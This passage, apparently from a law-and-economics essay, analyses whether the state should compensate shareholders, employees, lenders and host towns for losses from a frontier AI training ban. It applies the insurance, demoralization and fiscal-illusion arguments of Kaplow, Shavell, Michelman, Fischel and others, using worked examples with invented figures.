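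Shavell himself finds the explanation incomplete, because insurers can pass risks to reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) or to investors, who should welcome a risk unrelated to hurricanes or recessions. He notes, however, that cover against earthquakes and floods is also scarce, even though insurers should be able to pass on those risks in the same way. He is less persuaded by the legal scholars Masur and Nash, who suggest that insurers can't price the risk of legal change. Insurers have sold policies on risks for which they had no statistics, including damage to the legs of the actress Betty Grable.

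### Cover that exists

The exceptions Shavell lists would help little with a frontier AI ban. Ordinary liability insurance usually pays if courts expand an insured company's liability for harm, but it doesn't pay for extra precautions. The insurer can raise the premium or exclude the new risk at renewal. Business interruption insurance normally requires physical damage to the insured's property, so it would not normally cover losses from a data centre idled by law.

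Shavell also mentions individually negotiated policies against specific tax changes, and insurance against expropriation by foreign governments. Expropriation insurance might help an American company if another country seized its data centre, but not if the company were subject to a general ban at home.

The academic discussion of insurance for frontier AI concerns harm from AI rather than losses from a ban. For example, Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, considers when buying insurance reduces harm despite moral hazard. A policy that pays the victims of an AI accident does not compensate shareholders whose company must stop training models.

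It is unclear whether any insurer now sells cover against a frontier AI ban. Specialist insurers negotiate unusual policies in private, so such cover could exist without being advertised. Judging by the policies on tax changes, a large company might be able to arrange similar cover, at least for a named bill and a limited sum.

Investors can also hedge by making a second investment that gains when the first one loses. Someone worried about a ban could bet against the shares of chipmakers. Shavell points out that such hedges take some expertise, that the available shares may not match the risk, and that the bet loses money if prices rise. The employee in the example would have another problem if her employer forbade staff to bet against its shares. A bet that paid out only if a particular bill became law would match the risk better, but she would need someone willing to stake hundreds of thousands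 of dollars on the other side.

### Kaplow's reply

Kaplow's *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action* (1989) adds private insurance to his model. Risk-averse investors choose how much to invest and how much cover to buy. Insurers charge a premium equal to the expected payout. The government decides what share of losses to compensate and pays for it with a tax that doesn't depend on anyone's investment.

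If insurers can see whether a ban has happened, they can offer a fixed payout. In the earlier example, the developer could pay a $6 billion premium for a policy that pays $24 billion after a ban. With $9 billion invested, it would make a profit of $9 billion whether or not there was a ban. Because the payout is a lump sum, the policy would remove the risk without causing overinvestment, so relief from the state could only add a distortion.

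Kaplow's more surprising result concerns insurers who can observe only the loss, not the event or the investment. They must pay a share of the loss, which encourages customers to invest too much. Insurers add the cost of this to the premium, so customers buy only partial cover. It might seem that the state should cover the rest.

Kaplow argues that the state should not add relief to private insurance, because customers have already decided that more protection isn't worth its price. State relief distorts that decision because the premium no longer reflects the full price of the cover. Suppose an insurer covers 20% of a developer's loss and the state covers 30%. If the developer responds by investing more, the expected payouts of both rise, but the premium reflects only the insurer's share of the increase, which is two-fifths of the total. Kaplow shows that people buy some private cover on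 top of any partial relief and, in the simplest cases, end up with more total cover than they would have chosen without the state. In his model, the best level of relief is therefore zero, even though private insurance is imperfect.

Kaplow's comparison depends on private insurance being for sale at a fair price. Shavell observes that neither Kaplow, in his 1986 article, nor Graetz, in an earlier one, considers whether such insurance exists. If it doesn't, a risk-averse person can't reproduce the state's protection privately, and the comparison no longer applies. A small promise of compensation then does more good than harm. In the developer example, promising a fraction q of the lost value reduces the surplus by q² billion dollars, so a promise of 10% costs only $10 million. The benefit of reducing a serious risk is larger than this at first, but each increase in the promise adds less. For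 a risk-averse person with no other cover, the best payment of this kind is therefore only part of the loss.

Kaplow also assumes that investors judge the risk correctly. Those who think a ban is impossible won't buy insurance at any price, though relief wouldn't distort their investment further. He would still prefer compulsory insurance, because a premium paid in advance makes even these investors bear the cost of the risk they create. Compulsion also prevents adverse selection, because nobody can opt out. For frontier AI, the premium could be a levy on each new training cluster, with a payout if a ban follows. Kaplow adds that the state might have to forbid extra private cover, because people who bought it would again invest too much.

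Blume and Rubinfeld prefer compensation after the event because they think the failures of the private market would also undermine government insurance sold in advance. Their objection has less force against insurance funded by a compulsory levy. But legislators would have to pass the levy, and if they can't yet agree on a ban, they may not agree to insure against one either.

Compensation may also avoid paperwork for bans that never happen. Private insurance requires a contract in advance for each of many possible laws, whereas the state has to act only when one passes. Kaplow answers that the same is true of market risks, such as a fall in demand, and that people deal with both kinds of risk by diversifying. This is a good answer for a pension fund, but not for an employee who can't sell her shares to diversify.

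Shavell instead concludes from the lack of insurance that the law itself should be milder. When a regulation is at the level that best balances its costs and benefits, relaxing it slightly barely reduces its net benefit to society but lowers the risk for everyone it affects. By this reasoning, a legislator might set the computing threshold for a ban a little higher than would otherwise be best. That makes sense only if the danger rises gradually with computing power. If a system just above the threshold could cause a catastrophe, even a small relaxation could do great harm. A milder rule also helps diversified investors, who hardly need it, as much as it helps the employee.

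### Whether compensation is insurance at all

Some defenders of compensation accept the comparison with insurance but deny that private insurers could replace the state. Kades (1994), in *Avoiding Takings “Accidents”*, argues that the no-compensation result ignores the government's own need for incentives, especially since it has a monopoly over information about possible takings. Insurers would therefore be pricing a risk that the government understands better than they do. A ban debated openly in Congress would give them more information than a treaty negotiated in private.

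*Uncompensated Takings*, an article in the Texas Law Review, rejects the comparison altogether. It concedes that private insurance could answer many of the usual arguments for compensation. For example, insured owners have less reason to feel demoralized, and owners share the burden if they all buy insurance. But it argues that government compensation for taken land differs from insurance in two ways. Taxpayers who own no land help to pay for it, though they have nothing to insure. The public also gains from taking the land, whereas a house fire benefits only those who profit from the repairs.

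The article illustrates the second difference with a shopper who leaves a grocery store without paying for a carton of milk. If a bystander or an insurer reimburses the shopkeeper, the shopkeeper has lost nothing, but the shopper has still done wrong. The article argues that the public must likewise itself pay for land it takes, even if the owner is insured, and calls this requirement "relational justice". It also argues that the inefficiencies that worry Kaplow are probably negligible. That would have to be shown separately for an industry that spends as quickly as frontier AI.

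This argument supports some payments after an AI ban better than others. A government that seized a training cluster to run its own research would be like the shopper, and the owner's insurance would not excuse it from paying. A ban that leaves the cluster with its owner and forbids one use of it fits the example less well, because the public doesn't acquire anything it can use. The public benefits from the restriction, but it benefits from most regulation, and the article accepts that justice doesn't require compensation for every loss from a change in the law.

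### Which losers pass the test

Large technology companies might lose the most money, but they have a weak claim to insurance from the state. A company's losses fall on its shareholders, most of whom also have other investments. Kaplow suggests that, as a rough approximation, economists can treat such investors as indifferent to risk.

Founders may be an exception, and they expose a weakness in the test. Under logarithmic utility, a founder with $1 billion, 80% of it in the company, has a risk premium of $131 million. That is a thousand times the employee's, so in dollars the founder needs far more insurance. But a founder who is free to sell shares and keeps them has chosen to take the risk. It therefore makes sense to add to Blume and Rubinfeld's test a requirement that the claimant could not reasonably have reduced the exposure beforehand.

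Most venture funds would fail this condition because they deliberately concentrate their investments. A fund with half its money in frontier developers could lose half its value. But if its investors are pension schemes and endowments with only a small part of their money in the fund, their loss will be slight. The fund's managers might lose much more, though they accepted that risk in return for a share of the profits.

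Pension savers have less control over their investments, because someone else often chooses for them, but their exposure is usually small. If a ban would reduce a saver's $300,000 by 5%, the loss would be $15,000, and the risk premium for a 25% chance of that loss would be about $70. Protection from the risk is therefore worth little to the saver, who might still have other grounds for complaint.

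How much a ban hurts a lender to a single data centre depends on the lender's size. In the earlier example, a bank lost $20 million on a loan after a ban. That is 2% of the bank's capital if it has $1 billion and 80% if it has $25 million. The smaller bank might fail, but it could have lent less or sold part of the loan, and it charged interest for the risk it kept. If its failure would harm depositors or other borrowers, bank supervisors can address that harm without insuring the bank's owners against a ban.

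Employees with shares they can't sell have the strongest case for state insurance. They could lose a large part of their wealth, they can't diversify, and they have little influence over how much their employer invests. If a ban also cost the employee in the example $100,000 in earnings, her risk premium would rise from $131,000 to about $213,000.

An employee's claim could be weaker if the company regularly lets staff sell shares, because those who keep theirs are in the founder's position. A known promise of compensation could also weaken the claim, because it makes shares more attractive as pay, so employers could offer less cash. Part of the compensation meant for employees would then go to the companies and subsidize frontier development.

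Host towns are harder to judge. A town that borrowed to build roads and water pipes for a data centre can't easily replace the tax revenue it expected. *Insuring Takings Claims* (Serkin 2016) found that local governments generally can't insure against another legal risk, claims by owners who say a regulation has taken their property. But a town's debt is spread across many people. If 4,000 households share a $20 million debt, each owes $5,000, or 2.5% of the wealth of a household with $200,000. That is a small loss by the standard of the test. It would be much larger if house prices also fell, and residents can't diversify out of their homes. The data centre might also keep operating by running existing models, in which case the town would lose little.

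### If the whole market falls

Diversification protects an investor only against losses that other investments don't share. A frontier AI ban might reduce share prices generally, because chipmakers, power companies and construction firms depend on AI spending and other companies expect to profit from using AI. If the whole market fell by 20% (an invented figure), someone with $1 million in a broad index fund would lose $200,000. With a 25% chance of a ban, the risk premium would be about $4,300, over a hundred times the $38 calculated earlier.

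The employee would be worse off too. If the $200,000 she holds outside her employer's shares were in the same index fund, a ban would leave her with $160,000, and her risk premium would rise to about $158,000. Private insurance would also cost more, because investors dislike backing policies that pay out just when their other savings have fallen.

Kaplow notes that the state is in principle no better placed than financial markets to absorb a risk that affects everyone. If all taxpayers have lost a fifth of their savings, compensating them all means taxing them to repay themselves. The state can borrow, but that only shifts part of the loss to later taxpayers.

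The state can still move losses to people who are better able to bear them. After the market falls, a taxpayer who started with $1 million in the index fund has $800,000, and the employee has $160,000. Under logarithmic utility, an extra dollar is worth five times as much to the employee as to the taxpayer. A general fall in the market therefore weakens the case for compensating diversified investors but leaves a strong case for compensating someone in the employee's position.

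Some savers would also have an offsetting gain. An accountant who expects advanced AI to replace her might lose part of her pension in a ban but keep her job for longer.

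## Weighing demoralization against the cost of settling claims

Kaplow judges compensation by how it changes investment before a ban, and Blume and Rubinfeld by how much risk it removes from people who can't insure. Michelman (1967), in *Property, Utility, and Fairness*, focuses more on what happens when the state refuses to pay. The losers feel cheated, and other people who see this may decide that their own investments are less safe than they had thought. Michelman counts these reactions as a cost of the measure and compares them with the cost of preventing them by paying.

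Michelman built on the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who thought people would not work hard or invest freely unless they could rely on keeping much of what they produced. Taken alone, that argument would rule out almost every reform, because nearly all of them disappoint somebody. Michelman wanted a way to tell which disappointments are bad enough to justify compensation.

### Three quantities and a rule

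Michelman defines three amounts, all measured in dollars:

- Efficiency gains are a measure's benefits minus the losses it inflicts. The benefits are what the winners would pay to get the measure adopted, and the losses are what the losers would demand before agreeing to it.
- Demoralization costs have two parts. One is the distress that losers and their sympathizers feel specifically because the state offers no compensation. The other is the value of future production lost because losers, sympathizers and worried onlookers work or invest less, or because of social unrest.
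- Settlement costs are the time, effort and resources needed to reach settlements good enough to prevent demoralization. They include the cost of settling every similar claim that officials couldn't readily tell apart from the ones they meant to pay.

The settlement cost is what the state and the claimants spend on lawyers, valuers and court time. It excludes the compensation itself, which only moves the original loss to taxpayers. That original loss is not part of the demoralization cost either.

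The state will incur settlement costs if it compensates losers and demoralization costs if it doesn't, so it should compensate them only if settlement costs are lower. If even the lower cost exceeds the efficiency gains, the state should drop the measure.

Miceli and Segerson summarize an argument by the economists William Fischel and Perry Shapiro that this rule falls between two standard tests of efficiency. A change passes the Pareto test only if it leaves nobody worse off. It passes the Kaldor-Hicks test if its winners gain more than its losers lose, even if nobody compensates the losers. Suppose a ban has efficiency gains of 3, demoralization costs of 4 and settlement costs of 5. It passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, but Michelman would reject it. If the gains were 10, he would adopt it without compensation, even though it would then fail the Pareto test.

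Fischel (1996), in *The Political Economy of Just Compensation*, also counts as settlement costs the moral hazard that a promise of payment creates and the economic damage done by the taxes that finance it, since people who face higher taxes may work less or try to avoid them. Michelman's definition doesn't mention taxes, but for a large payment they can matter more than all the other settlement costs.

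### The rule applied to four groups of losers

The figures in this table are invented. They assume that each dollar raised in tax does 30 cents of damage to the economy, and they leave out moral hazard. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Group | Compensation | Demoralization cost if unpaid | Settlement cost if paid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | 120 | 5 | 40 (4 for claims, 36 for taxes) | Don't pay |
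| Employees with shares they can't sell | 5 | 6 | 2 (0.5 for claims, 1.5 for taxes) | Pay |
| Lenders | 10 | 1 | 3.5 (0.5 for claims, 3 for taxes) | Don't pay |
| Host towns | 1 | 1 | 0.4 (0.1 for claims, 0.3 for taxes) | Pay |

The shareholders' 5 consists of 1 for distress and 4 for lost production. The employees' 6 consists of 2 for distress and 4 for lost production, assuming that engineers at start-ups in other industries would become less willing to accept shares as part of their pay.

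Adding up the smaller cost in each row gives $8.4 billion, so the ban is worth adopting only if its efficiency gains exceed that amount. People who think the ban would prevent a catastrophe will expect gains far larger than this. If it would instead do more harm than good, the gains are below zero and no compensation scheme can make it worth adopting.

The result for shareholders depends on whether settlement costs include the damage done by the taxes that fund compensation. If that damage is left out, settlement costs 4, less than the demoralization cost of 5, and the state should pay. It seems right to include the damage, because it is real. But it might be much smaller if the money came from a levy on new training clusters, as in the compulsory insurance discussed earlier, and that would strengthen the case for paying shareholders.

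Whether employees should be compensated depends on whether officials can tell them apart from other shareholders. If they can't, paying employees means paying every shareholder. Settlement then costs 42 and prevents demoralization worth 11, so neither group should be paid. A scheme for employees therefore needs a clear test of who qualifies, such as holding shares that the company's own rules prevented staff from selling.

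### Whether a loser could accept the practice

Michelman also proposes a test of fairness that doesn't depend on adding up costs, adapted from early essays by the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls argued that unequal arrangements are just if people would have agreed to them as equals, before knowing which position each would occupy. They would give the most weight to the worst position, since any of them might end up in it. Under Michelman's test, refusing to compensate is fair if the loser ought to be able to see that consistently refusing such claims exposes people like him to less long-run risk than consistently paying them.

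Such a person would lose his share of the benefits if generous compensation made useful measures too expensive for the state to carry out. But if the state pays little, he may be left with a large loss that nothing later makes up for.

A diversified investor might expect ten reforms in his lifetime to cost him $2,000 each. If the state compensates everyone and he pays tax in proportion to what he receives, he gets $20,000 back, but the taxes and the damage they do cost him $26,000, so he should prefer a state that doesn't compensate. The employee in the earlier example, who loses $800,000 at once, can't expect lower taxes to make up for her loss. It is fairer to compensate her, unless compensating people like her would block many useful reforms.

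The fairness test and the cost rule can give different answers. Michelman describes officials who close a wilderness area to aircraft and then to vehicles, forcing the owner of a small hunting and fishing camp to shut it down. Few people will hear about it, and paying him might encourage many similar claims. An official who cared only about total costs might refuse to pay and keep the matter quiet, but Michelman thinks fairness rather clearly requires payment. The closest case under an AI ban might be an obscure company that had staked everything on one large training run.

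The cost rule can also favor compensation when the fairness test does not. If losers are furious about a practice that a patient and reasonable person would accept, their fury is a demoralization cost and may justify paying them. Michelman leaves this fury out of the fairness test. Otherwise, a practice would become unfair merely because somebody failed to see that it was fair. A billionaire founder's anger could therefore count under the cost rule but not under the fairness test.

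### Whose confidence would fall

The lost production could occur in industries that the ban doesn't touch, but not in frontier training, which the ban forbids whether or not the state pays. A developer's unwillingness to build banned systems therefore doesn't count against refusing compensation. If developers become unwilling before the ban because they expect no payment, Kaplow would call that a benefit.

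Investors in lawful AI have the most reason to worry. Because the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill could change every year, a company that trains somewhat smaller models could well fear being banned next. In biotechnology, a firm that works with dangerous pathogens might see the ban as a precedent, while an insulin maker probably would not. Some energy companies would lose directly because they had built power plants for data centres. Others, such as the owners of nuclear plants, have faced political risk for decades and would learn little from an AI ban.

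Even in lawful industries, not all caution is harmful. Take a lawful company whose returns match those of the AI developer in the earlier example. If the true chance of a later ban on its work is 5%, it should invest about $14.4 billion, for an expected surplus of the same size. Suppose the state's refusal to pay today's losers leads it to believe the chance is 20%. It then invests only about $10.2 billion, and its expected surplus falls by $0.36 billion. Eleven companies making this mistake would together lose about $4 billion, which is the lost production assumed for shareholders in the table.

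But if the company had thought itself perfectly safe and learned from the refusal that the true risk was 5%, its investment would fall from 16 to 14.4 and the surplus would rise slightly. Refusing payment therefore causes a harmful drop in production only when it makes investors overestimate the risk. Paying also has a small cost, because a company that counted on compensation would overinvest and waste 0.04. Fischel would count that waste as a settlement cost.

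Frightened investors sometimes rush to invest instead of investing less. Fischel points out that landowners who see a neighbour's empty plot lose its value may hurry to build on their own plots, hoping that the state will have to pay for a finished building. He counts this as demoralization too, because the buildings go up before anyone needs them. An AI company could similarly rush to release a model that it would otherwise have tested for longer.

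Michelman gives a reason to think the fear might not spread. Americans compete for liquor licences and build along navigable rivers, although they know that the government can make those investments worthless without paying. He thinks people tolerate such exceptions to compensation as long as they are clear and narrow. A rule that the state won't compensate for bans on technologies that could kill millions of people might be narrow enough, if officials didn't stretch it.

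### What makes a loss look arbitrary

Even if Kaplow is right that political and market losses are economically alike, Michelman's argument requires that they affect people differently psychologically. Otherwise, leaving political losses uncompensated would demoralize people no more than a storm does. He suggests that people can adjust to random harm but remain anxious when a majority can harm them deliberately, because it may target them again. They also have to spend time and money defending themselves. He admits that this is an unproven assumption about behaviour.

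If Michelman's account is right, a loss demoralizes people most when it looks like exploitation. This is more likely when the loss is large and falls on a few people, when those people get little in return, and when they had no power to win concessions. Doubt about the measure also makes demoralization worse, because an uncompensated loss from a questionable reform can look like plain redistribution. A ban that half the country considers a mistake therefore creates a stronger claim to payment than one that nearly everyone supports.

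Fischel illustrates several of these points with the military draft, which he treats as taking men's labour for less than its market price. More than 70% of American men born between 1922 and 1927 served in the Second World War. Paying so many soldiers market wages would have required crippling taxes, and draftees could see that most men their age were serving too. During the Vietnam War, far fewer than half of men that age served.

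Fischel also uses demoralization to explain why opposition to the draft grew in the late 1960s, when inductions had risen from about 100,000 a year to about 300,000. The standard economic objection is that a draft wastes talent by choosing soldiers almost at random, and the waste is greatest when the army needs few of them. If that were the main reason for opposition, opposition should have peaked in the 1950s. But by the late 1960s, soldiers' real pay had fallen and more of them were dying, while civilians prospered and many Americans doubted that the war was doing any good. Draftees under 21 also couldn't vote until 1971.

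This is suggestive, but protest is a poor measure of demoralization. In Fischel's account, the protests gained force once the government limited the exemptions that had protected college students, who were much better organized than other young men. The men who had been going to Vietnam without protest may have been just as demoralized. After an AI ban, the companies would probably complain the loudest, even if their employees or the host towns had suffered more.

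If Fischel's reading is right, a treaty that stopped every country's developers would demoralize American companies less than a ban in the United States alone. They would see their foreign rivals make the same sacrifice and would find the benefit easier to believe in.

How the small number of developers affects their claim is less clear. Fischel argues that when a regulation burdens only a few owners, settling their claims costs little and demoralization is high, partly because a small group will suspect the state chose it for its lack of political influence. That suspicion makes sense for a few owners of undeveloped land whom local homeowners can outvote, but much less for some of the richest companies in the world. These companies can lobby for exemptions and may well get them, though their employees have no comparable influence.

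The loss would look more arbitrary if the government had earlier encouraged the investment. Many American states exempt data-centre equipment from sales tax, and an owner who accepted the exemption could reasonably feel tricked if the government then banned the data centre's main use. The complaint is weaker if one government made the offer and another imposed the ban, though the owner may not care much about the distinction. A company that built a cluster after officials had warned against it would have little reason to feel tricked.

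The case that Michelman found most offensive involved a brickyard near Los Angeles. The owner built it far from any houses, where it bothered nobody. The city then grew around it and banned brickmaking there, which cut the value of the land from $800,000 to $60,000. The Supreme Court allowed the ban without compensation. If the owner had opened the yard in an existing neighbourhood, Michelman would have refused him payment, because closing it would only have made him give back what he had taken from his neighbours.

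Supporters and opponents of a frontier AI ban could both use this example. Opponents would compare developers to the original brickmaker, who did useful and lawful work until society changed around him. Supporters would say developers have exposed everyone else to danger from the start. Michelman's test is whether the conflict with other people's expectations should have been apparent when the owner invested. By that standard, developers have a better claim to compensation for money they spent on frontier training before anyone took the danger seriously than for money they spent last year.

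### Why settlement would be expensive

Frontier model weights are harder to value than land because they are not regularly traded, while similar plots of land sell all the time. A developer's past spending is a poor guide, because one expensive training run may produce a market leader and another a failure. The value also depends on competitors' next releases, which could make a model that would have earned billions nearly worthless within months. After a ban, nobody could find out whether that would have happened.

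Company valuations don't solve the problem. Suppose investors valued a private developer at $100 billion in January and $200 billion in July, and a ban passed in August. Claims based on the two dates would differ by $100 billion, and each side would have good arguments for its preferred date. They would also disagree about how much of the July price came from work that the ban leaves lawful, and how far talk of a ban had already lowered it. With so much at stake, both sides would have reason to spend heavily on experts.

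The number of claims could also grow. If the state pays a developer for an unreleased model, a software company that designed its product around that model may ask for payment too, and so may the firm that contracted to supply the electricity. Michelman's definition of settlement costs includes the cost of settling all the claims that officials can't distinguish from the first.

Employees hold shares in the same companies, but their claims may not raise the same difficulty. Michelman requires only a settlement good enough to prevent demoralization, and a capped or standard payment might achieve this without anyone working out exactly what the employees' shares were worth. Paying shareholders the same way would save their lawyers a good deal of work, but it would not reduce the taxes, which make up most of the settlement cost in that row of the table.

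Compensation itself may also upset some people. The legal scholar Daniel Farber suggested to Fischel that environmentalists would resent payments to landowners they consider undeserving, and Fischel agrees that this resentment belongs among the settlement costs. Someone who believes AI companies gambled with human survival might be appalled to see the state pay them. If enough people felt that way, their resentment would weigh against paying even claims that are easy to value.

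### Whether anyone can measure demoralization

The most obvious objection to the rule is that nobody knows how large demoralization costs are. Michelman concedes that asking the losers would be useless, because they don't know how demoralized they will be and have reason to exaggerate. He wants officials to estimate how ordinary, reasonably sensitive people would react. That leaves officials room to choose an estimate that suits the budget. Fischel replies that people do value fair treatment, and that economists shouldn't ignore a cost because it is harder to estimate than lost wages.

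For many decisions, a rough estimate of demoralization is enough. In the table, demoralization among shareholders would have to be more than eight times the assumed figure before the state should pay them. The figure for employees could fall by almost two-thirds and the state should still pay them. An official could start with the settlement cost, which is easier to estimate, and ask whether demoralization could plausibly exceed it.

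A deeper problem, which Graetz raised about reliance, is that the law itself helps shape what people expect. Davidson (2011), in *Property's Morale*, observes that this reasoning can be taken much further, as Kaplow arguably does. If the government announces that all property rights may change, nobody can reasonably expect them not to, and nobody has grounds to feel cheated. But that works only if people believe the announcement, and they won't if the government usually compensates people for such changes.

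Expectations also change with ordinary practice. Fischel notes that when factory smoke was normal, the economist A. C. Pigou suggested subsidizing owners to reduce it, but that today hardly anyone would pay a company to stop. Miceli and Segerson's survey of land regulation describes a general rule Fischel has proposed based on such norms. The state owes owners compensation if it demands more than the normal standard of their community, but not if it only makes them meet that standard.

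Fischel's normal-behavior standard gives opposite answers depending on which group officials treat as the community. Almost no companies train frontier models, so a ban would only require a few developers to behave like everyone else. Among frontier developers, though, training a larger model every year is normal.

Professional investors may feel little demoralization. A venture fund expects many of its companies to fail, and its managers have probably listed regulation among the possible reasons. Michelman also suggests that people suffer more from losing a distinct thing they thought of as theirs than from an equal fall in their total wealth, though he considers this the most doubtful of his assumptions. If so, destroying a model would demoralize the team that built it more than it would a pension fund that owned 1% of the company.

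Leaving even a calm investor uncompensated can be costly, because of the lobbying that worries Shapiro. An investor who treats politics as one more business risk could spend more on fighting the next ban than an angrier but less experienced one would. The cost rule therefore favours paying people who are good at fighting bans, a somewhat uncomfortable result that the fairness test avoids.

### Confidence that a ban might create

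Davidson accepts that changes in the law can demoralize people but thinks this account is incomplete, because some people hesitate to invest for fear that the law won't change when it needs to. After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, many ordinary investors stayed out of shares and housing because they feared further market shocks. A government that responds to such dangers can make people more willing to invest, an effect Davidson calls a morale benefit. He points to research showing that people become excessively cautious after some bad experiences and are more willing to take part in a system they consider fair.

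A frontier AI ban could reassure someone deciding whether to spend years training as a translator, or a company that fears attacks by AI-assisted hackers. Davidson acknowledges that the same change can reassure some people and alarm others. The research he cites is about risk and fairness in general, so it can't show which group would be larger after an AI ban.

Morale benefits mainly support adopting a ban, not refusing compensation. The translator is reassured because the state acted, and she would be just as reassured if it also compensated the developers. Under Michelman's rule, her confidence counts as an efficiency gain. It would affect the decision to compensate only if people came to believe that the cost of compensation would stop the state from acting next time.

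## Asking what a duty to pay does to the government's decision

If compensation is expensive enough, a government may decide not to change the law. Some economists and lawyers consider this a good reason to require compensation, because they worry about fiscal illusion, the tendency of officials to ignore costs that do not appear in their own budget. Suppose a city council wants a private field for a park that would be worth $3 million to residents. The field is worth $5 million to its owner, so taking it would leave the city as a whole $2 million worse off. The council may take the field anyway if it can have it for nothing, but will look for a cheaper one if it has to pay the owner $5 million.

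Blume and Rubinfeld made this argument alongside the insurance one in their 1984 article, observing that compensation puts the cost of regulating on the regulator's own budget. The argument applies whether or not the owner is risk-averse. A government that ignores a billionaire's loss makes the same mistake as one that ignores an employee's, so the argument supports paying people who would fail the insurance test.

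### Votes and budgets

In *Making Government Pay* (2000), the legal scholar Daryl Levinson attacks the assumption behind this argument. A company that has to pay for its pollution will pollute less because its owners keep the savings, but officials don't keep the money a government saves. Levinson argues that they respond to votes rather than money, so a duty to pay changes their decisions only if it changes how voters and organized groups treat them.

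A duty to compensate can make a ban harder or easier to pass. If most voters gain from a measure but have to compensate the losers through their taxes, they may turn against it, as Blume and Rubinfeld would hope. But if 150 million taxpayers shared a $40 billion payment to AI companies, each would owe about $270, and few would campaign over that. The companies would also have less reason to fight the ban, so compensation could help it pass.

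Levinson also points out that governments don't collect most of the benefits of what they do. A ban that prevented $100 billion of damage would not bring the treasury $100 billion. If officials cared only about cash, making them pay for every loss would lead them to regulate far too little.

When a US court orders the federal government to pay for taking property, the money usually comes from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation that the Treasury administers, rather than from the regulator's budget. The Department of Artificial Intelligence in the Sanders and Casar bill could therefore lose such a case without cutting any jobs. Legislators would find it much harder to ignore a compensation scheme in the bill itself, because Congress would have to vote for the money and opponents could quote the total. A duty to pay is therefore more likely to influence legislators deciding whether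 to pass a ban than officials enforcing one.

### When most of the benefit goes abroad

The usual worry is that governments regulate too much because they ignore owners' losses. When a danger crosses borders, they may also ignore most of the benefits of regulating it, because those go to foreigners, who can't vote in their elections.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a country's ban on frontier AI would be worth $100 billion to the world, including $25 billion to the country's own voters, and would cost the country $10 billion in lost output. A government that serves its voters would adopt the ban because their $25 billion gain exceeds the $10 billion cost.

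Suppose the government must also pay investors 40. The payment can exceed the lost output because some of the developers' lost profits go to other companies in the country, such as those selling lawful AI systems. The payment moves money from taxpayers to shareholders, so its only real cost is the damage done by the taxes, which is 12 at the earlier table's rate of 30 cents per dollar. A government that counted only real costs would compare a benefit of 25 with a cost of 22 and still adopt the ban. But officials who treat the whole payment as a cost compare 25 with 50 and reject it, and the world loses a net benefit of 90.

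The duty to pay makes the government count the investors' losses, but not the larger sum it also ignores, the 75 that other countries would gain. Without the duty, the government ignores both and still reaches the right decision. The same problem arises if much of the benefit goes to future generations, who, like people in other countries, can't vote.

Other countries could solve this by contributing. If they paid just over 25 of the 40, even officials who counted every dollar would adopt the ban, and the other countries would still gain almost 50. But each would prefer that the others pay, so they might never make the offer.

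### Bans that a duty to pay would rightly stop

The same duty can prevent a mistake. Suppose officials believe the ban is worth 25 to their voters, but the danger is largely imaginary and the ban is actually worth 2, with no benefit abroad. Lost output is still 10 and the payment is still 40. Officials would adopt the ban if they didn't have to pay, and the country would lose 8, but a duty to pay leads them to reject it.

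Officials see the same three figures in both cases, so a duty to pay discourages the good ban as much as the mistaken one. Stopping the mistaken ban saves 8 and stopping the good one loses 90, so the duty would be worth having only if more than about 92% of such bans were mistakes.

An opponent of the ban would dispute the 8. If frontier AI would have brought better medicines and faster research to the whole world, a mistaken ban might also cause a loss of 90, mostly abroad, and national officials would again ignore the foreign losses. The duty to pay would then be worthwhile if more than half of bans were mistakes. How much weight to give fiscal illusion therefore depends on how dangerous and how useful one thinks frontier AI is, and the theory determines neither.

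Officials may know that a politically motivated ban does harm. For example, makers of smaller AI systems might finance the governing party and stand to gain 20 if their larger rivals disappeared. The rivals' investors would lose 45, the rivals' customers would lose 15, and nobody would be safer. Officials who ignore the losers would pass the ban, at a net loss of 40. If they had to pay the investors 45, giving their supporters the 20 directly would be cheaper, but much harder to disguise.

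Bell and Parchomovsky (2010), in *The Hidden Function of Takings Compensation*, consider this the main purpose of compensation. They argue that if governments could take property without paying, politicians would use the power to move wealth from the politically weak to the politically strong, and keep some for themselves. Compensation reduces the profit in such deals, but it doesn't stop a property developer from lobbying officials to seize a neighbour's land for its project. To address that, they propose a separate charge on the developer's gain.

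The equivalent for an AI ban would be a tax on the extra profits of companies whose rivals the ban removed. In the example, a tax of 20 would leave the party's supporters no reason to want the ban. Kaplow's argument against taxing winners applies here, because companies that expected the tax would invest too little in lawful systems. The case for the tax depends partly on whether lobbying by the winners is a bigger problem than a shortage of lawful AI.

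Bell and Parchomovsky also conclude that paying too much creates a worse corruption risk than paying too little. Suppose a struggling AI developer owns a cluster that cost $5 billion and would now sell for $3 billion. If the state refunds the original cost after a ban, the developer gains $2 billion from being shut down, and it could share that gain with politicians who arrange the ban. A developer that expects to be paid too little will resist the ban instead.

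Saul Levmore, whose work Bell and Parchomovsky summarize, would make compensation depend on the losers' political power. He thinks a price control on a single business calls for compensation, but a similar control on a whole industry usually doesn't, because the industry can defend itself politically. A threshold based on computing power looks general, but a legislator could set it to catch only one company. The House bill's threshold would cover many companies' models, so it would be hard to present as an attack on any one of them. A threshold set just below the largest model yet trained would deserve more suspicion.

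### Charging the government without paying the owners

Ordinary compensation makes the government pay and gives the money to the owners. Michael Heller and James Krier, also legal scholars, proposed separating the two in *Deterrence and Distribution in the Law of Takings* (1999). Making the government pay is meant to deter bad measures, and giving owners money is meant to distribute the loss fairly. Since a case may call for one and not the other, there are four possibilities:

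| | Owners receive money | Owners receive nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator pays | Ordinary compensation | The regulator pays into a separate fund |
| The regulator doesn't pay | A separate fund pays the owners | No compensation |

The top-right option suits someone who fears both bad bans and overinvestment. In the earlier example, the government would pay $24 billion for banning equipment worth that much, but the developer would receive none of it and so would still invest the efficient $9 billion. It is hard to make the charge matter to officials, who would hardly notice a transfer to another public account that they could spend from next year. Developers would also have little reason to sue a government that failed to pay, since they wouldn't get the money.

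The bottom left suits someone who thinks governments are too slow to ban dangerous technologies but wants to protect employees. A levy on training clusters could compensate them without drawing on the regulator's budget, so officials in the global example would still compare 25 with 10. But the arrangement gives up any protection that a duty to pay offers against a mistaken or corrupt ban.

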